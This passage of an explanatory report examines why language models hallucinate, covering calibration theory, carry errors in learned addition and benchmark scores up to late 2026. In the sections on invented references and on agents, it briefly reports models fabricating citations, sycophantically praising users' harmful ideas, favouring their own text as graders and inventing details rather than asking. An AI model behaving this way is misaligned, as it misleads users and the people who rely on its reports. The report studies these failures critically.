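# Why capable language models still hallucinate and make systematic errors

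## What do hallucination, systematic error and approximation mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a test from 11 May 2025, when they asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for the birthday of the first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

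Each answer is a real calendar date in the requested format, so someone who asked only once would have seen no sign of an error. The prompt also allowed abstention, which means declining to answer, but the model gave a date anyway.

### How developers train a model and how it answers

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A training program feeds it text from a huge corpus, and the model repeatedly assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). After each prediction, the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens the predictions become good, but many are still guesses. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral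 Codex Ten, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr." The model can predict from the patterns of English that a surname comes next but not which one, so its best guess is a common name such as Smith.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the style of its corpus. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the corpus does not label statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, human ratings of its replies and automatic scores, such as whether its code passes tests. This makes the model far more useful, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes a side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the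 user proposes.

When someone types a question, the trained model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software running the model usually samples from these, meaning that it picks one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the reply ends. If the model spreads its probability over many dates, each reply still gives one definite date, often a different one each time. This is likely with birthdays that the training text seldom or never mentions, because they follow no pattern from which the model could work them out.

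### Three ways of going wrong

Researchers agree on the core meaning of "hallucination" but differ on the details. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that the falsehoods are confident. When they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, all three were wrong: ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They acknowledge that hallucination becomes complicated to define and measure when a reply contains several vague claims, and they avoid the problem in their mathematics by working with an abstract set of errors.

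Another test is whether a claim has support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) required models to cite a source for each factual assertion in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, then checked the claims against evidence. A claim can fail this test even if it is true. Some authors also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool its results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. In this report, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, including a claim that its cited source does not support. Admissions of ignorance and invented details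 in a requested story do not count.

A systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of input, however often someone runs the model. For example, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, mostly from 2025, on 10,000 sums each, with 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Unless a model could run code, its accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most wrong answers were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slid a few places sideways. In a "close carry" error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a one anyway, or the column adds up to 10 and the model carries nothing. Together these account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those from GPT-5 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the columns that add up to 9 or 10, the failures look like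 independent random draws, so one can predict where such a model is at risk but not which of those columns it will get wrong.

Instability means that a model's answer changes when nothing relevant has changed, for example when a question is rerun or reworded. The word DEEPSEEK has one D, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in ten separate trials, it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

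All three terms can apply to a single case. DeepSeek's count was a false statement given as fact, it was wrong in every trial, and it varied between trials. Asking again reveals only the variation, so it would not have exposed the error if the model had answered 2 all ten times.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has many critics. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that it personifies software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Alexander has almost the opposite objection. He thinks the word makes models look crazy, when they are doing something like a pupil guessing on a multiple-choice exam. A guess on such an exam can gain a point and carries no penalty, and he argues that training works the same way. He prefers the term "shameless guesses" because shame stops most people from bluffing through a whole essay, and a model has none.

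The journalist Benj Edwards proposed the term "confabulation" in 2023, borrowing it from psychology, where it means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. Some technical papers have since narrowed the term. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that are arbitrary or contradict one another across repeated runs. Kalai's three birthdays fit this definition. A popular misconception that a model repeats word for word on every run is still a hallucination, but it isn't a confabulation in this narrower sense.

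The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce "bullshit", meaning text produced with no regard for whether it is true. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care about the truth.

These names imply rival theories. "Bullshit" implies that truth plays no part in how the model arrives at its words, while "shameless guess" implies that the model outputs its best estimate, however weak. Alexander believes that studies of models' internal activity show them registering that weakness. Three wrong birthdays are not enough to tell which theory is right. "Hallucination" is the standard term, and this report uses it only as a label for the output, without suggesting that the model perceives anything.

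### Approximation and completion

Approximation here means improvement that lowers average error over the inputs a system meets, with no guarantee for any single input. Completion means having the rule or fact itself, so that every case in a stated domain comes out right. Neither term is an established technical one. The closest established pair is "statistical learning" and "exact learning", and the main message of *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) is that doing well at statistical learning does not imply doing well at exact learning.

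Addition shows the difference. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, took apart a very small network that they had trained to add five-digit numbers. It was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Ten billion such sums exist and the network saw about 1.8 million, so it could not have memorised the answers. It wrote its totals from left to right, as a language model writes text, and so had to commit to the highest digit first. For a typical digit in the middle of the answer it combined information from three columns:

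- the digit's own column, for the basic sum;
- the next column to the right, which might send over a carry or might add up to exactly 9;
- the column after that, whose carry a 9 would pass along.

This works for nearly every sum. It fails when a carry has to move further, as in 445 + 555, where the 1 carried from the units has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) put that design's accuracy at 99% in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, about what calculation predicts. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least two columns adding up to 9 can start in three places, so this happens in 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of sums.

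A better network might lose the carry only when it must cross three or more columns that add up to 9. Those sums make up 2 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09% of the total, so the network gets 99.91% of five-digit sums right. It still fails on 15,555 + 24,445, where it loses the last carry and answers 30,000 instead of 40,000. This is approximation, because the network gets most sums right but not all of them. The written procedure taught in school, which works from the right and carries as it goes, is completion because it gets every sum right.

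The word "approximation" also fits in a more literal sense, since a wrong sum can be close to the correct total, for example off by three. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that as a transformer learned to add, its answers clustered more and more tightly around the correct totals while the lower digits were still often wrong.

### How a low average hides a high local error rate

The average error rate of a system mixes together inputs on which it does well and inputs on which it does badly. Write *e* for the average and *q* for the share of inputs that belong to some difficult group. Then

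*e* = *q* × (error rate in the group) + (1 − *q*) × (error rate elsewhere).

If all the errors fall in the group, the second term is zero and the error rate in the group is *e*/*q*. For example, if the average error rate is 1% and all the errors fall on 2% of inputs, the error rate on those inputs is 50%. For the imagined adding network, *e* and *q* are both 0.09%, so the error rate on long carries is 100%.

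The average error rate also depends on what the user asks. Suppose the difficult group makes up 2% of a test but 20% of a particular user's questions. The same model, which is wrong on 1% of the test, is then wrong on 10% of that user's questions. A test score applies to a new user only if that user's questions resemble the test.

A model can meet a threshold for average accuracy while failing every case of a particular kind. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, and an entry counts as successful if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right. About 0.3% of random ten-digit sums have a carry that passes through three or more consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9. An entry could get all of these sums wrong and still be likely to pass.

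### Completion has a domain

Training can sometimes remove a class of failure almost entirely. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 somewhat larger networks on data with extra examples of long carries in addition and long borrows in subtraction, and 29 of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. That is a very good approximation, and the internal structure of the accurate networks matched what an exact method requires. The test score alone could not have shown that they had learned a complete method, because even ten errors per million would mean 100,000 wrong answers among the ten billion five-digit sums.

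Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, went further and supplied a proof. Their network works on a grid that can grow without limit, reading one cell, writing a symbol and moving on. They trained it on records of every step of the schoolbook method, whereas most earlier work used only questions and answers. After training on 250 worked examples of decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, the network succeeded on 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tried. They then extracted a simple rule-following machine from the trained network and proved that it carries out the schoolbook method exactly, at any length. The proof needs further assumptions to cover the network itself, and they support these with tests. They warn against relying on tests alone, citing the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that handled random binary sums a hundred times longer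 than its training examples. Researchers later found that it failed on long carries.

Learning can therefore be complete, but only within a particular domain. The extracted machine adds any two whole numbers on its grid and does nothing else. A correct list of capital cities is complete for the countries on it. A system can still make errors when one of its parts is complete. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually used a short program to add, and the remaining errors came from sums where it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

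People also approximate. They estimate bills, guess on exams and misremember birthdays, and someone who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a long column of figures. The written procedure lets them check the column digit by digit and find the mistake.

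## How often do current models err, and which errors fade?

Language models have improved quickly on tests designed to be hard for them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. It also found that models now saturate tests in months that were supposed to stay difficult for years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the tests no longer distinguish between them.

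Factual reliability also improved over this period, but wrong answers remained common. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% wrongly.

### How AA-Omniscience works

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The topics cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model being tested gets each question once and answers in its own words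 without web search or other tools, so it can use only what it retains from training.

Each reply counts as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for every model:

- accuracy = correct replies ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect replies ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct replies − incorrect replies) ÷ all questions

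The net score runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page for April 2026, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so GPT-5.5 got 57 right and 37 wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 6. Its hallucination rate is therefore 37 out of 43, or 86%.

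GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% means that when the model didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of abstaining. Its error rate over all questions was lower, at 37%, because the hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly (0.43 × 0.86 = 0.37).

A low hallucination rate can make a model look better than it is. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but its accuracy and net score would also be 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models had a net score above zero when the test came out, so that program would have matched or beaten the other 36. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models and gives accuracy twice as much weight.

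### The first year of scores

The best net scores rose steeply. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the original paper, 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted at the launch that it ranked first because of its low hallucination rate, whereas the leading models from OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because they were accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20.

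In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. It had removed the saturated questions, so most models score lower on this version than on the old one. Even so, the top score rose from 33 to 54, which probably understates the improvement. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The table below breaks down the results of three models. Artificial Analysis published two of the figures in each row, and the others are calculated from those two using the definitions, so they are approximate. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

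| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the new version, but it still answered more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was about nine percentage points lower, but it made less than a quarter as many errors because it declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions. Of the replies that were plainly right or wrong, Carbon was right about 93% of the time, Fable 76% and GPT-5.5 61%, though GPT-5.5 was tested on the older set of questions.

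Carbon leads on net score because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Fable would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. That smaller penalty might suit someone who plans to check every answer anyway.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46. Because it gave so few wrong answers, a net score that low means it got at most about 48% of the questions right. It abstained or gave a partial answer on most of the rest.

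Additional reasoning made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 57% at its "xhigh" setting and 56% at "high", and Fable scored 68% at "Max" and 67% at "xhigh". This would be expected if most of the questions test recall of facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a stranger's birthday.

These percentages differ from the error rates an ordinary user meets, because Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions and has since removed the ones that became easy, and because many chatbots can search the web. The averages also hide differences between subjects. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across the six domains came from three different companies. Each model answers each question only once, so the scores don't measure how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

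Some evidence suggests that models have not simply memorised the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes part of the new version and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Repeating old experiments on new models

AA-Omniscience tracks one broad kind of error. Two researchers at Stanford University repeated old experiments on newer models to find out which particular flaws fade. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers that appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the prompts that first revealed them to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

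Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared from newer models, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. These lasted about 16 months on average after the paper that described them. The researchers published the analysis as a blog post, without peer review.

One of the prompts asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", which even strong models used to get wrong. Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in November 2026 that newer models almost always answer three. The shortest-lived behaviour, reasoning at great length about simple arithmetic, disappeared about six weeks after researchers described it. That is very little time to retrain a model in response to a paper, so developers may already have been working on the problem. At the other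 extreme, models described Black women as "resilient" unusually often for more than three years.

The 16-month average doesn't predict how long any given flaw will last, because it covers only the behaviours that disappeared. More than twenty others persisted in some form. Recent papers also pull the average down. A behaviour described in late 2025 that had disappeared by late 2026 counts as lasting a year at most, while a longer-lived behaviour from the same paper has no end date yet and is left out.

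Using the original prompts makes old and new models directly comparable, but it favours the new ones, because published prompts can end up in training data and developers can test their models on them before release. A model that answers the famous strawberry question correctly may still miscount the letters in a less famous word, and retesting with the original prompt would not show this. The retest is good evidence that models have stopped failing these 50 experiments in the old way, but weaker evidence that the underlying weaknesses are gone.

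One author told users not to hold overly fixed ideas about what these systems can and cannot do. That seems right however one reads the results, because a list of model failures from 2024 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Invented references

Invented references were once among the best-known hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, invented citations about 78–90% of the time in one set of experiments, according to Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026). In the Stanford retest, the newest models invented almost no citations, or none. The two tests used different prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

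Fabricated references in scientific papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, as Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, pointed out in response to the retest. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The number of false references depends on both the error rate and the amount of use. If the rate falls to a fifth of its old level while people generate ten times as many references, the number of false ones doubles. A researcher who still uses a 2024 model does not benefit from the lower rate.

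Invented quotations also continue to appear in print. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) lists two cases. The *New York Times* found several fabricated or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Benj Edwards, the journalist who had proposed the word "confabulation", lost his job after he published invented quotes in a story about an AI agent. These cases show that even people who know the subject well still miss such errors, though they cannot establish a rate.

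A real reference can also fail to support the claim it is cited for, and this kind of hallucination has proved harder to remove. On the HalluHard test, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of wrong references to 7%, but the sources it cited failed to support 29.5% of its claims, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

Models have similar trouble when answering questions about a set of documents. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes a test of 20 models in which GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for the quality of its answers. Its score dropped to 59 when it also had to cite the right place in the documents. The best model under the stricter rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76. GPT-5.4 often gave a correct answer with a citation that did not lead to the evidence.

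### Which agent failures have improved

The errors described so far occur in written answers, but agents can also take wrong actions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, over many steps to complete a task. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026 to find where agents still fail and where they have improved.

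Reported progress has been clearest on short, well-defined tasks. Agents have become good at choosing the right tool for a single request. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, compared with about 78% for people. The 61.7% result came from a system built specifically for such tasks. Agents also improved at narrow coding tasks, such as fixing a described bug in a single project that already has tests.

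Some of the apparent progress in coding came from poor measurement. When researchers re-examined one agent's results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, its success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. Some tasks had leaked the solution into material the agent could see, and others had tests too weak to catch a bad repair. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that the improvement since 2024 remains after such corrections, but is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

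Models improved much less on tasks where an agent must satisfy many requirements at once. In TravelPlanner, for example, the agent has to plan a multi-day trip that meets a budget and many other conditions. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met the individual conditions far more often. A later reasoning model, o1-preview, reached about 10%. The best result, about 65%, came from combining a model with separate software that checked its plans.

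Other failures recurred across the papers. In long sessions, agents lost track of their original goal and began to repeat steps. Teams of agents often did little better than a single agent, because their roles were unclear or they failed to pass on information. When a request left out a necessary detail, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking the user. DeepSeek-V3 made a similar error when it gave a birthday it did not know, but an agent may also act on the value it invents, for example by booking a flight for a made-up date.

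These findings are better evidence of the relative difficulty of problems than of how often agents fail now. The review is a narrative one, written without a protocol fixed in advance and without rechecking the figures. Many of the figures are for models from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4's 0.6% is almost no evidence of how an agent released in late 2026 would perform. A failure can also look permanent because nobody has repeated the experiment, and many old results no longer held in the Stanford retest. TravelPlanner scores rose considerably once researchers tried newer models and added a checker.

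### Why some errors disappear and others grow

The errors that disappeared quickly tend to be ones that a program can detect. A program can count the Rs in "strawberry", search a catalogue to see whether a paper exists, and count tokens to see whether a model has reasoned too long about a simple sum. Developers can turn such checks into automatic scores for post-training, which may be why these errors faded. This would also explain agents' progress on short coding tasks, where tests show whether a repair works. The explanation is a conjecture, but it fits most of the cases above.

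Gaps in factual knowledge can't be fixed by correcting a single habit. Training a model to give the right birthday for one person does not help it with the next person. A developer can give the model more knowledge or train it to abstain more often, and the AA-Omniscience scores show evidence of both. These errors have become less common over the past year but have not disappeared. Claims that their sources do not support are also hard to eliminate, because checking one requires reading the source and judging what it says.

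A few flaws have grown. The Stanford researchers found three behaviours that were stronger in modern models:

- They approve of users' preferences more often.
- They favour their own writing more strongly over text by people or by other models.
- They are worse at producing random numbers.

The second of these affects evaluation directly, because companies increasingly use language models to grade other models. For some of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, partly to reduce each judge's bias towards its own model family.

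Models' poor performance at generating random numbers does not fit the explanation above. A simple statistical test can detect a poor random sequence, yet newer models do worse than older ones. Developers may see little reason to work on the problem, since a model that can run code can call an ordinary random-number generator.

Approving of users' preferences is a form of sycophancy, and training may be part of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because users complained that the chatbot praised whatever they proposed, including harmful ideas. According to Gubailovsky, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings of replies, which taught the model to please people rather than help them. The retest suggests that the broader tendency has nevertheless continued to grow.

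## Why does learning to predict text leave false statements?

Some false statements originate in pretraining, before developers start turning the model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They conclude that a base model would make false statements even if its corpus contained no errors, because predicting text well means guessing wherever the corpus doesn't supply the answer. Post-training can remove many of these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers score tests, which a later section covers.

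### What pretraining rewards

A base model gives a text x the probability p̂(x), the product of its next-token probabilities along the text. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the corpus. A text with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a text's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

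A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in real text. For example, Smith might follow "my friend Mr." 30% of the time. If we count only whether the next word is Smith, a model that gives Smith a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.64, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.69, and 0.3 reduces it to 0.61, the lowest possible value.

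If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, no date is much more likely than any other, so the best prediction gives each one a probability of about 1/365. A date sampled from these probabilities is wrong about 364 times out of 365. The model could avoid the error by continuing with "actually, I have no idea", but real sentences that begin "she was born on" almost never continue that way, so giving that continuation a high probability would increase the loss.

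*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the forerunner of this work, illustrates the conflict between prediction and truth with a made-up sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

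A model trained to predict whole documents at once would face the same statistical pressure to guess as one trained to predict one word at a time. This is because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss on a document equals the total loss on its tokens. Writing one word at a time, which people sometimes blame for these errors, may still cause errors for computational reasons, for example if a model begins a sentence that it has no true way to finish.

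### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days for which she forecasts 80%, and so on. Calibration is easy to achieve. Someone who forecasts the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

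A model that writes text is calibrated when its probabilities for statements match how often those statements occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala stress that the match has to hold for statements, not just for tokens. Trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it, are calibrated for tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

The 2025 proof needs only a weak form of calibration. Choose a threshold, and let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above it. The miscalibration is

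δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where p̂(A) is the share of the model's output that falls in A and p(A) is the share of real text that does. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing a sample of its output with a sample of training text.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose that 60% of the model's output falls in A but only 50% of real text does. Multiplying all the probabilities in A by a factor *s* slightly below 1, then rescaling everything so that the total is 1 again, reduces the loss, because at *s* = 1 the slope of the loss is p̂(A) − p(A), which is 0.1 here. This kind of adjustment can reduce the loss until the slope reaches zero, so any model flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ.

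There is some direct evidence that base models are calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 charts the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards the match was much worse. This supports the theory, but the chart covers one old model choosing between four answers, and calibration over whole statements is much harder to measure.

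### From writing statements to classifying them

Proving that base models must make errors is hard because some models make none. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never produces a false statement, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free corpus, but both predict new text very poorly. A perfect predictor would also avoid errors, but training it would take an impractical amount of data.

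Kalai and colleagues get around this problem by linking writing statements to answering a yes-or-no question, "Is this output valid?" They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then they imagine a test in which half the items come from real text and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

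Any language model can take this test. Look up the probability that the model gives to each item, and classify the item as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. The theorem is

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- *m* is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
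- δ is the miscalibration, with 1/|E| as the threshold.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates an accepted one more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier may also reject a valid statement because the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. Real text makes up half the test, so the share of real text at or below this threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output at or below the threshold differs from that by at most δ. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of this output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. Adding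 the results for the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

The table below applies the theorem to one person's birthday. It assumes that real text always gives the date, that "I don't know" also counts as valid, and that the true date isn't 3 July. That leaves two valid statements and 364 errors.

| What the model does | *m* | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true date, which it saw in training | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
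| Guesses all 365 dates equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always answers 3 July | 0.501 | 1 | none | 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the calibrated guesser. It does not constrain the error rates of the other two models that lack the date, because both are badly calibrated. One of them is always wrong and the other never is, so giving up calibration makes it possible to avoid errors but does not ensure it.

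### Facts that appear only once

To use the theorem, we need to know how often the classifier fails. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she saw only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 200/1,000, or 20%. The reasoning is to treat each recorded bird in turn as if it were the next one, and compare it with the other 999. For 200 of the 1,000 birds, the species doesn't appear among the others, so a fifth of them would have been new.

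The same calculation for facts gives the singleton rate:

singleton rate = number of facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of training examples

The denominator of the singleton rate counts statements, so a famous person's birthday counts many times. If a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements, of which 800 concern 50 celebrities and 200 concern 200 other people, one statement each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once.

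If 20% of birthday statements in the training text are singletons, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in that text, and the singleton rate estimates how often the model will have to write about them. The model may still get every singleton right, since it may have memorised them all. The 20% estimate depends on people coming up as often in prompts as they do in the training text. A user who asks only about obscure people would see a much higher error rate.

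If the missing birthdays are random and independent, the proof can link singletons to the classifier by treating those birthdays as if they were drawn after training. The classifier is already fixed by then, so on average it gets half of those items wrong. The theorem multiplies the classifier's error rate by 2, which turns that half into the full share of missing birthdays.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve the problem, and the theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated model reproduces those replies about as often as they occur in the text, but they reflect gaps in the original writers' knowledge, which differ from the model's own. When the model does give a date for someone absent from its training data, it is still guessing.

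### How large the corpus has to be

"At least about 20%" leaves out several corrections. The full theorem for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%, and for birthdays it reads

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The term 2/364 takes off about half a percentage point. The term with N allows for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative, and it can be large. The next table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, so that δ = 0.

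| Birthday statements in the corpus (N) | Correction for sampling | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The theorem guarantees nothing until the corpus contains about 330,000 birthday statements. With 100 million, it guarantees an error rate of 18%, close to the rate the simple rule gives. N is the number of examples of the relevant kind of fact, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens may be too small if it contains few such examples.

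The theorem's lower bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate of one calibrated model. This model memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

In a talk, Vempala called the work by Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of monofacts, Kalai and Vempala's term for facts that appear once.

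Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases and had the strongest effect where monofacts were common. The percentages imply a corpus of about 5,000 examples, for which the sampling correction in the 2025 theorem would exceed 100%. The relationship still held, suggesting that the corrections are very conservative and that the simple rule is useful for corpora much smaller than those in the table. However, simulations with neatly separated facts differ greatly from a model trained on the web.

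### Patterned facts and arbitrary facts

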